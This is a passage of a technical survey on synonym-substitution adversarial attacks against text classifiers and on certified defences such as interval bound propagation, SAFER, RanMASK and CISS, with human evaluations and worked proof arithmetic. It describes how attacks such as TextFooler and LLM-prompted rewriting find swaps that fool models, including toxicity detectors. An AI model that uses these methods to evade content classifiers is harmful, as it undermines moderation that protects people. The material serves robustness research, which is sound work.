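These estimates depend heavily on the independence assumption. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that it is false, but they think it makes the estimates too generous to the attacks, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. The estimates could also be too harsh, because some texts may have many words with good synonyms while others have hardly any. If swaps were valid 48% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 5.5% of texts with three swaps would be valid, four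 times the formula's figure. If all texts had three swaps, the true share of valid texts could in principle be as high as 24%. Even then, about three quarters of the attacks would fail the test, so the main conclusion holds, although "96% to 99%" is more precise than the method allows.

The ratings also depend on how well the raters understood the task. In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit in the same place in a sentence. Hauser and colleagues added an example to the instructions, planted test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected raters who gave strange answers. Studies without such checks may have counted many antonyms as preserving the meaning.

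### Why the odd words fool the model

Hauser and colleagues noticed that the attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In the news articles, the median word that TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted appeared 18 times. In the Yelp reviews, the figures were 4,240 and 19. A model has had little chance to learn the meaning of a word it has seldom seen. The inserted words were also more often typical of a wrong class.

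Their defence first trains the model on such words. It replaces up to 40% of the words in each text, choosing those that most affect the model's output, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, and trains the model on both the original and the altered text. At test time, it makes eight copies of the text, replaces 40% of the eligible words in each at random, and adds up the model's raw scores for the copies.

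On news articles, the extra training cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, and the second step cut it to 3.9%. On Yelp, the rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% and then to 4.4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than one point. However, Hauser and colleagues ran the attack against the model without the second step, then checked how many of the resulting texts the second step corrected. They acknowledge that a real attacker could search against the whole system, so 3.9% is not comparable with the success rates of attacks on other defences.

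The defence is also somewhat at odds with the claim that the swaps are mostly nonsense. It replaces 40% of the eligible words with neighbours, most of which a reader would presumably reject, and the model still classifies nearly all texts correctly. The other words must therefore contain enough information about the topic or the verdict.

In a second experiment, Hauser and colleagues fixed the flaw in TextFooler's sentence filter, which compares each version with the one just before it, by making it compare every version with the original text. The success rate against an undefended model fell from 85.0% to 24.9% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp, so a large part of TextFooler's success had come from letting the meaning drift.

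### Checking swaps against a dictionary

Human raters can show that swaps are bad, but they can't always show why. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the candidate lists. They examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in 4,140 news articles. For each swap, a program guessed the original word's sense from its sentence, then checked whether WordNet listed the replacement as a synonym for that sense.

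Only 20.2% of the swaps matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% used a synonym from a different sense, and 3.8% changed only the form of the word, for example from a verb to a noun. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", PWWS offers both "commend" and "urge". WordNet lists "commend" under the sense the reviewer meant, which is to express a good opinion. "Urge" belongs to another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, so "I highly urge it" changes the meaning.

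The program sometimes guessed the wrong sense of a word, so the split between 20% and 75% is approximate. But the raters in Hauser and colleagues' study, who used no dictionary, accepted 13% of PWWS swaps in context, so the large majority of swaps are poor by either method.

Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles, drew the top 30 candidates for each word from the other sources, and sorted them by type. The table gives the average number of each type.

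| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

By this count, fewer than one in a hundred candidates from the counter-fitted vectors is a proper synonym. WordNet is a very strict standard, though. Chiang and Lee treat membership of a synonym set as a minimum requirement, and they did not ask people to rate the many words outside it. Research on lexical substitution, the task of replacing a word in a given sentence, suggests that lists of approved substitutes leave out many good ones. In a survey for *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025), users preferred a program's substitutes even to the reference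 answers in standard datasets. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) describes human annotations for a related task as "largely subjective and incomplete" and warns against treating every departure from them as an error. Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, which also suggests that more substitutes are acceptable than the figure of 0.22 in 30 implies, although those swaps had already passed TextFooler's filters.

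Chiang and Lee found that the filters do little to repair a bad list:

- **Word similarity.** They measured how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, so raising the threshold favours swaps such as "recommend" to "recommends".
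- **Sentence similarity.** Swapping in antonyms lowered the Universal Sentence Encoder's score about as little as swapping in synonyms. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher, when many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or below.
- **Grammar.** They deliberately spoiled an average of 4.37 verbs in each of 1,039 correct news texts. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

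These results also affect the strict attack of Morris and colleagues. Its high word-similarity threshold favours swaps that change only a word's ending, and its grammar checker misses many that are ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee report that the attack often swaps in ungrammatical verb forms. A text with such a swap violates the grammar constraint, but a wrong verb ending hardly ever changes whether a review is positive, so the model is still wrong if it misclassifies the text.

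### Whether readers still give the original label

For a benchmark, the most useful experiment is to show people the altered text on its own and ask them to label it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 participants and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant labelled five altered texts mixed with five unrelated, unaltered ones, all at most 50 words long. Later in the questionnaire, participants saw altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

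Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Some of the errors on altered texts are therefore ordinary disagreement, and the attacks account for about 17 points. The 71.86% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between attacks. The table includes three attacks not yet discussed: CLARE, which takes its substitute words from a masked language model, a greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, and a variant of the genetic attack by Wang and colleagues.

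| Attack | Correct labels from readers | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' genetic attack | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Jia and colleagues' genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Sememe attack | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 55.4% | 1.7 |

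For the first four attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the originals. For the last two, readers did little better than chance, so a model that is marked wrong on these texts may often be right. Attacks that take their words from masked language models are the worst at keeping the meaning, as one would expect, since words with opposite meanings, such as "superb" and "dreadful", can fit the same gap.

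The result for Jia and colleagues' attack is the most relevant to the stepping-stone claim because the attack uses their word lists. Readers' accuracy on the altered reviews was less than five points below their accuracy on the originals. This supports the claim that swaps from those lists usually keep a review's label, at least when the attack may change no more than 20% of the words.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning at every swap, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave 86% the original label. Both results can be true because a review can lose its details, its tone and some of its grammar and still be recognisably negative. TextFooler's score on reviews therefore overstates classification errors much less than the 4% estimate suggests. The score is still weak evidence that BERT fails on ordinary English,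 since participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

Longer reviews seem to keep their labels better after substitution. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that see only the model's answers and can make few queries. Ten volunteers labelled altered versions of 50 short film reviews and 50 IMDB reviews. For the short reviews, which average 20 words, the volunteers gave the original label between 62.8% and 70.4% of the time, depending on the attack. For the IMDB reviews, they did so between 86.9% and 90.6% of the time for four of the five attacks, but only 64.4% of the time for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which changes far more words when it has few queries. *LBA* gives no human accuracy for unaltered reviews, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain accuracy in the sixties.

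*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a single swap from Jia and colleagues' list preserves a sentence's sentiment. The attack first changes a test sentence into a different but natural sentence, then looks for a synonym swap that changes the model's answer on the new sentence. Annotators labelled the sentiment of 100 original and 100 constructed sentences, each with and without the swap. The swap left the label unchanged in 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the constructed ones.

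Zhang and colleagues conclude that the substitution keeps the meaning of most sentences, but they measured only sentiment. They counted the original and altered sentences as a match only if both were rated positive or both negative. Two neutral ratings counted as a mismatch, so the figures probably understate how often the sentiment stayed the same. The attack chose the synonym pair whose two words the model rated most differently. Some pairs were close in meaning, such as "bleak" and "somber", but others were not, as when "horror fans" became "horror stalkers".

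The lower figure for the constructed sentences is unsurprising, because the program picked sentences that changed the model's answer, and some of the new answers may have been correct.

All of these label studies used sentiment, so the reassuring figures for reviews give no reason to expect the same in natural language inference.

### Large language models as writers and judges of swaps

Newer attacks can ask a large language model for the substitutions. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an existing method that tells the model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then checks whether the result changes the model's answer, making up to twenty attempts. Unlike a WordNet lookup, a language model can take into account a word's sense in its sentence. But the model may not follow the instruction to keep the meaning, and repeated attempts select for outputs that change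 the answer, including those that do so because their meaning has changed.

Human evaluations of recent attacks give little evidence that fluent replacements preserve meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that evaluators judged 7% of the attack's texts to have kept the original meaning, 63% to have changed it and 30% to be nonsense. The attack takes replacements from a masked language model, which the paper names as a possible cause of the changed meanings. The attack can also delete words, which probably explains much of the nonsense, so these results don't measure substitution alone.

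A substitution that reads naturally can do more harm than an awkward one. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of automated peer review, prints two attacked versions of a sentence about a machine-learning model. TextFooler's version calls the model a "paragon" and refers to "implicit relation discovery", while BERT-Attack's keeps "model" but refers to "explicit relation discovery". "Paragon" is obviously wrong, and a reader can guess what it replaced. But a reader who sees only one version cannot tell that "implicit" and "explicit" have been swapped.

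Researchers also use language models to check the altered texts. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label them. It gave the original label to 61% to 66% of the altered short reviews, depending on the attack, and to 91.5% of the unaltered ones. The volunteers' results were close to these, although their texts were made with a somewhat larger query budget. Without the volunteers, the result would have been ambiguous, because the substitutions may also cause GPT-4o to mislabel a text whose meaning hasn't changed.

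Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, filtered the output of attacks on programs that detect toxic comments. They ran 25 attack recipes, some of which edit characters, and collected 936,742 altered texts. In one good example, "imbecile" became "knucklehead". In a bad one, an attack replaced "idiots" with "organisations" and "stupidity" with "achievements", and the comment was no longer toxic. They removed duplicates, bad grammar, unnatural text and texts that no longer seemed toxic, which left 264,672. To count as still toxic, a text had to pass both a language model and a specially trained classifier. The language model alone was only 76% accurate.

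Human annotators checked 200 texts at each stage and found that 88.5% of the raw texts and 94.2% of the filtered ones were still toxic. This improvement is barely larger than chance could produce. The filter is also biased, because it keeps a text only if two automatic judges classify it as toxic. It therefore discards the texts that every automatic judge would misclassify, which may be the most useful ones for a benchmark.

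Judges can also be too strict. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), language models checked 529 small edits to reviews and rejected half of those that humans had labeled correct. They rejected some edits for poor fluency or for changes in meaning that the human labels did not cover. Strict judging is suitable for collecting a small set of clean examples, but it would distort an estimate of how often an attack keeps the meaning.

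### Covering more words than necessary

Defenders can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that the list only has to contain the synonyms an attacker might use, even if it contains other words too. If a model gives the correct answer on every text in a large set, it also gives the correct answer on the texts in that set that keep the original meaning. Certified accuracy over a generous list is therefore still a lower bound on robust accuracy over a stricter one.

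A successful attack may have used a substitute that changes the sentence's meaning. The studies of whether substitutions keep the meaning therefore weaken reported attack success rates more than they weaken proofs of robustness.

Recent work on proving robustness still relies on broad synonym lists. *S-GBT* (2026) defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a space of word vectors, and requires the model's answer to stay the same for every combination of them. This definition does not account for the word's sense in the sentence.

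Robustness to word substitutions reduces accuracy on texts where the difference between two listed words matters. Suppose "baffling" is listed as a substitute for "riveting". A model that is robust on the positive review "a riveting ride" must also classify "a baffling ride" as positive. If another reviewer writes "a baffling ride" as a complaint, the model gets that review wrong. Training cannot prevent this error, because the model would have to give the same text two different answers to be right in both cases.

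How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring the difference between bad synonyms, such as "riveting" and "baffling", depends on how often that difference decides the label. A long review usually contains other evidence, so the model can still classify it correctly, but a ten-word review or an SNLI hypothesis may not. Models trained to withstand every substitution on a list do tend to lose accuracy on unaltered texts, although bad synonyms may not be the only reason.

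A stricter list reduces this problem, but the guarantee then covers fewer substitutions. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, a model no longer has to make the same prediction when "riveting" is replaced with "baffling", but the guarantee may also exclude fair synonyms that fall below the threshold.

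## Whether robustness to every substitution can be trained and proved

If a model only adds up word scores, checking each position separately is enough to prove it robust, but a neural network combines the positions. Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which computes ranges instead of examining individual texts. The first range contains every input the attacker can give the first layer, the next contains every output that layer can then produce, and so on up to the model's answer.

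### A box around the allowed words

A network represents each word as a vector. Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, v1 and v2, the text is the single word "best", and an attacker may replace it with "better" or "finest". The model computes the score v1 + v2 − 2.5 and classifies the text as "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| best | (2, 1) | 0.5 |
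| better | (1.5, 1.4) | 0.4 |
| finest | (2.2, 0.6) | 0.3 |

The model is right on all three words, but interval bound propagation keeps only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, which are 1.5 and 2.2 for the first and 0.6 and 1.4 for the second. These limits describe a box. The lowest score in the box is −0.4, at the corner (1.5, 0.6), so the proof fails. No word has this vector, which combines the first coordinate of "better" with the second coordinate of "finest".

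The model is nevertheless robust on this text, and a tighter shape would let the method prove it. The three word vectors form the corners of a triangle, which is their convex hull. A linear score is always lowest at a corner, so its minimum over the triangle is 0.3 and the proof succeeds. But a triangle soon becomes hard to track through a network, whereas a box needs only two numbers per coordinate.

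Each kind of layer has a rule for turning input ranges into output ranges:

- **Linear layers.** If the inputs have lower limits l and upper limits u, and the layer computes a·x + b, the output range is μ ± r, with μ = a·(l + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − l)/2. In the example, μ is 0.35 and r is 0.75, so the score lies between −0.4 and 1.1.
- **Functions that only rise.** The method applies the function to both limits.
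- **Products.** The extremes of a product lie among the four products of the limits. If one factor is between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the range is −4 to 8.
- **Softmax.** This function turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one. The share of item c is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits: e^(u_c) / (e^(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} e^(l_j)). If two items have scores of 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, the first item's share is between 0.50 and 0.88.

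Jia and colleagues added the last two rules to a method that already had the others. Language models need these two because an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time, uses products to control what it keeps in memory, and attention uses softmax to set each word's weight. If the range of the final score lies entirely on the correct side, the model is right on every text in the perturbation set.

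### Training on the worst case

For a network with ordinary training, the ranges come out so wide that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore made the ranges part of the training. If f is the usual loss on a review and u is the upper limit that the ranges give for the loss on any altered version, they minimised

(1 − κ) f + κ u

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. They started with boxes shrunk to almost nothing around the original words and let them grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

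Jia and colleagues also put a small trainable layer between the fixed GloVe vectors and the boxes, which proved essential. To see why, suppose that in the example this layer replaces the two coordinates with their sum and their difference. The words become (3.0, 1.0), (2.9, 0.1) and (2.8, 1.6), the new first coordinate runs only from 2.8 to 3.0, and the lowest possible score is 0.3. The words are the same, but the box now fits them more closely in the direction that affects the score. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, Jia and colleagues could not certify more than 52.2% of their development reviews.

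They compared this method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each text to the training data. Each cell gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
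| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The best IMDB model's robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by less than one point. Testing a defence only against attacks gives no such limit. On SNLI, training on randomly altered copies brought most of the measured benefit, presumably because an eight-word hypothesis has far fewer altered versions than a film review.

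The LSTM did worse than the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues suspect that its ranges widen as they pass through hundreds of steps, one for each word.

Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. But training took two to four times as long as usual.

The interval-trained model's remaining errors were also mostly on reviews it had been unsure about before the attack. In 14% of the cases where an attack fooled it, it had classified the original review correctly with more than 70% confidence, compared with 92% for the ordinary model. Attacks on the interval-trained model either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed altogether.

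Clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%, and on SNLI from 83% to 79%.

### Tighter shapes

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how far a word's vector can move in any direction before the model changes its answer. They bounded each layer's activations between two linear functions, rather than two constants, and carried these bounds through the network. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard, so they computed a proven lower bound and searched for substitutions that gave an upper bound. In one illustration, "odd" lies within the proven distance from "strange", so the swap is safe, while "timeless" lies between the two bounds, so whether that swap is safe remains unknown.

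La Malfa and colleagues studied small networks that had received no robust training. For some IMDB texts, the proven safe distance for a single word was larger than the whole space of word vectors, so replacing that word with any other, synonym or not, could not change the network's answer. This result covers only one word at a time, in texts of at most 100 words, and gives little assurance against an attacker who changes every word at once.

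Dong and colleagues used the convex hull, but for training instead of proof. Their attacker may place a word anywhere in the hull of its allowed substitutes:

v̂ = Σ_j w_j v(s_j), with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

Here s_1, s_2 and so on are the allowed words, and v gives their vectors. Unlike the words themselves, the weights w can change in small steps, so a computer can move them in the direction that most increases the model's error. Dong and colleagues computed the weights as a softmax of unrestricted numbers to keep every step inside the hull.

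Most points in the hull are not word vectors. For example, equal weights on "best", "better" and "finest" give (1.9, 1.0), which does not match any word. To push the attacker toward real words, the training subtracts a multiple of the entropy, −Σ_j w_j log w_j, from the attacker's reward. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and 1.10 when three words share it equally. Without the entropy term, a convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS on IMDB fell from 75.7% to 61.6%.

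Each batch of texts goes through ten steps of this search during training, and the model then learns to give the altered vectors the same answer as the originals. Dong and colleagues compared the results, again in percent, with those of interval training on IMDB.

| Model and training | Unaltered | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, interval | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| LSTM, convex hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |
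| Convolutional, interval | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Convolutional, convex hull | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

On SNLI, the gains under the genetic attack were about one point. An LSTM that used the word vectors from this training, with no other defence, reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with GloVe vectors.

Because the method needs only word vectors at the input, it also works on BERT. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. Both results were worse than those of the much smaller convolutional network, so BERT's pretraining helped little.

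Convex-hull training does not prove robustness, because its ten steps of search find a bad point in the hull but not necessarily the worst one. All the figures above are upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists a BERT model with this defence at 87.8% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Under TextFooler, the model's accuracy is 19.4%, compared with 10.3% for BERT without a defence. Many of TextFooler's candidates are presumably outside the lists used to train the defence. The clean accuracy is also ten points higher than Dong and colleagues reported, so the attack is clearly not the only difference between the two evaluations.

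### Why the boxes fail on deep networks

Interval bound propagation does not track how the numbers in a layer depend on one another, and the resulting error grows as layers are added. For example, if a layer turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b, and each input can vary by w, then each output can vary by 2w. A second layer of the same kind returns 2a and 2b, which can also vary by only 2w. The interval method gives 4w because it treats the second layer's inputs as independent. Its range is too wide by a factor of two after two layers and by a factor of 64 after twelve.

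The usual size of BERT has twelve layers, each with several operations, including products of two uncertain quantities. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and entered "N.A." in their results table because the ranges became too wide to use.

Boxes also need one vector per word, but BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so a swap can change the number of vectors as well as their values.

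### Proofs by voting

Another family of proofs treats the network as a black box. Randomised smoothing, which Huang, Marchant and colleagues used for edit distance, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the attacker cannot change the result. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the underlying model on its own.

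Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the copies by replacing every word with a random one from a sampling set, usually the 100 nearest words that a chain of synonyms connects to it. Let q be the overlap between the sampling sets of a word and its allowed substitute, meaning the share of words that they have in common, taking the worst substitute. If the attacker may change every word, no answer's share of the votes can shift by more than

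Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_L

The answer is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than 2Q. If three words have an overlap of 0.95 and all the others have an overlap of 1, Q is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, so a lead of 29 percentage points is enough. With fourteen such words, Q exceeds 0.5, so the lead would have to be more than 100 points, and even a unanimous vote can't prove that the answer is safe.

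This would not work for a long review if most words had imperfect overlaps. But when a chain of synonyms connects 100 words or fewer, all of them have the same sampling set, so the overlap is exactly 1 and swapping them does not weaken the guarantee. For these words, SAFER does much the same as giving all synonyms one vector. It treats only the huge group that contains both "good" and "bad" differently.

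Ye and colleagues proved that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone. They estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%. On IMDB, they certified 81.2% of reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.7% for interval training on the same synonym lists. With BERT, they certified 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, their certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though still above the 14.0% for interval training.

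The 87.35% depends on the substitution lists. When Zhao and colleagues reran SAFER with BERT on Jia and colleagues' more complicated lists, they certified 69.2% of IMDB reviews. Interval training got 68.6% in the same comparison, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had reported, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues did not use the language-model filter. Like attack success rates, certified accuracies are hard to compare across papers.

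SAFER also treats every word in a sampling set as equally likely. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises this because some synonyms are much closer to the original word than others. Its own method favours the closer synonyms, and also gives guarantees for insertions, deletions and reordering.

#### Hiding words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, objected that a defender cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use. Their defence, RanMASK, needs no list of synonyms because it hides a large random share of the words in each copy of the text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to programs that rank search results, explains that this works because, if an attacker has changed only a few words, a heavily masked copy is unlikely to contain all of them, and those left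 are usually too few to fool the classifier.

The proof counts the copies in which none of the changed words survive. If a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them and the attacker has changed d, the share of copies that the attack can affect is at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. For a news article of 40 words with 90% of them hidden, each copy keeps four. Five changed words then affect at most 43% of the copies, so the correct answer is safe if it has more than 93% of the votes.

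*MaskPure* (2024) reports these results for RanMASK on news articles. The last column shows the number of changed words that the guarantee covers for at least half of the articles.

| Share of words hidden | Accuracy on unaltered articles | Words covered |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

A topic classifier that sees one word in ten is still right nine times out of ten, but this accuracy owes as much to how easily a news article's topic can be identified from a few words as to the defence. *MaskPure* also describes a way to enlarge the certificates by reducing Δ with a factor estimated from the model's own votes. Certificates that use this factor are partly estimates.

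RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement of a few words, including "good" by "terrible", but a review with 103 replaceable words is far beyond what it can protect. SAFER's guarantee covers replacements at every position, as long as the new words are on its list of allowed substitutes, so it doesn't cover even one typing error.

RanMASK's scores under attack, unlike its proofs, need to be interpreted with some caution. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) trained a model on randomly masked texts and varied how many masked copies of each input voted on its label. The model withstood attacks best with a single copy and became more vulnerable with more. If masking itself made the model more robust, more votes should have helped. The paper concludes that most of the apparent robustness came from obstructing the attack's search, since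 answers that change randomly between queries give the attacker poor guidance.

#### Noise instead of words

Zhao and colleagues combined interval bounds with voting in a method called CISS. A shallow convolutional network, the encoder, first turns the text into a vector. Because the encoder is shallow, interval bounds on it stay tight, and they give a limit R on how far any allowed combination of swaps can move the vector. CISS then adds random noise to the vector many times. A small network converts each noisy version into a suitable input for BERT, which classifies it.

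With noise of standard deviation σ, and a correct answer that wins a share p of the votes, the answer is safe if

σ Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ R

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 0.9, the vector may move by up to 1.28. Training adds a penalty whenever R is too large for the votes, so the encoder learns to keep the versions of a text close together. BERT can be as deep as it likes, because no interval has to pass through it.

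Using the same word lists for every method, CISS certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 69.2% for SAFER and 68.6% for interval training. On Yelp, it certified 90.6%, compared with 80.6% for SAFER and 83.8% for interval training. Convex-hull attacks lowered CISS's accuracy on IMDB to 78.3%, which is again close to the certified figure. Each certificate requires about 30,000 noisy versions of the text.

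The name stands for "causal intervention by semantic smoothing". Zhao and colleagues argue that models learn accidental patterns, such as a link between jargon and negative reviews that arises because professional critics use more jargon and give harsher verdicts. They say an attacker can exploit this link by adding jargon to make a positive review look negative, and that noise removes the influence of such features. The guarantee depends only on R and the votes, not on this explanation.

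### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since the unaltered text is one of the allowed texts. The ordinary IMDB model of Jia and colleagues classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, while their best robust model had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Eight points of that difference, more than half, come from reviews that the robust model misclassifies even when they are unaltered.

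Bad synonyms in the lists can account for part of this loss, but they alone don't explain why Jia and colleagues' robust model was right on only 86% of the reviews it had trained on. The ordinary model did better than that on reviews it had never seen. A large enough network can normally memorise its training data, noise included, but making the robust model wider or deeper didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

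The convex-hull results support the second suggestion, at least for the LSTM. With the same word lists, the tighter shape raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points and accuracy under the genetic attack by 14.3. A model trained on boxes must also classify points like (1.5, 0.6) correctly, though no attacker can reach them, and this leaves it less able to tell real texts apart. For the convolutional network, clean accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, so the shape can't be the whole explanation.

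Most methods have a setting that trades one accuracy for the other. In SAFER, it is the size of the sampling sets. Ye and colleagues varied it for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Words in a sampling set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Up to 100 words, robustness increases with almost no loss of accuracy. Beyond that, the copies lose so much meaning that both accuracies fall. The loss can be much larger on a harder list. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as the noise increased, while CISS kept more of its accuracy at the same level of certified robustness.

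Jia and colleagues tried data augmentation with up to 64 randomly altered copies of each review, but the model never came close to the robustness of interval training. Random copies seldom include the rare combinations of substitutions that an attack searches for.

### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud proposed a cheaper way to limit what a swap can do. For a network F, they compute a growth bound matrix M, in which the entry M_ij is at least as large as the effect of input j on output i, per unit of change, anywhere in the input space:

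|∂F_i/∂x_j| ≤ M_ij

If a swap changes the inputs by δ, output i can change by at most Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|. The training loss includes the sum of M's entries, so training makes the network less sensitive overall.

Such a bound can be as loose as a box. In the example, both entries of M are 1. Going from "best" to "better" changes the coordinates by −0.5 and 0.4. The bound adds the absolute values of these changes, so it allows the score to fall by 0.9, from 0.5 to −0.4. The true fall is 0.1, because the two changes nearly cancel.

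Bouri and Saoud derived the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of sequence model that passes a running state from word to word. On IMDB, their convolutional network reached 90.2% on unaltered reviews, slightly more than with ordinary training. It scored 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under the sememe attack of Zang and colleagues. Interval training scored about 76% under all three attacks but only 81.7% on unaltered reviews. For an LSTM that reads in both directions, an epoch took 25 seconds with their method and nearly five minutes with interval training. S4 remained much weaker, scoring 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under the sememe attack.

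These are good results for a defence, but they don't prove robustness to every substitution. Bouri and Saoud report "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but that figure is the accuracy under the sememe attack. A certified accuracy would be the share of reviews on which the correct answer's lead exceeds the largest change that M allows.

They also report 90.6% under TextFooler for models that use BERT. In the set-up they describe, BERT turns the words into vectors and the growth bounds apply to the layers after it, so the bounds don't limit how far a swapped word can move BERT's output.

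*S-GBT* (2026) extends the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. For each pair of inputs j and k, a number T_ijk limits the second derivative of output i, and the guarantee becomes

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The first sum is already a valid limit, since M holds everywhere in the input space. Adding a second sum that is never negative can only loosen that limit, although the paper presents the result as a tighter guarantee. Any benefit must come from the training, which penalises both M and T and so makes the network smoother.

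The measured benefit is doubtful too. *S-GBT* reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, for a network with a clean accuracy of 63.3%. The first figure could not exceed the second if both covered the same texts. The 90.7% is again accuracy under the sememe attack, measured only on texts the model had already classified correctly. Bouri and Saoud, by contrast, describe their test texts as a random sample. Multiplying the newer figures by clean accuracy makes them roughly comparable. All figures are for the sememe attack.

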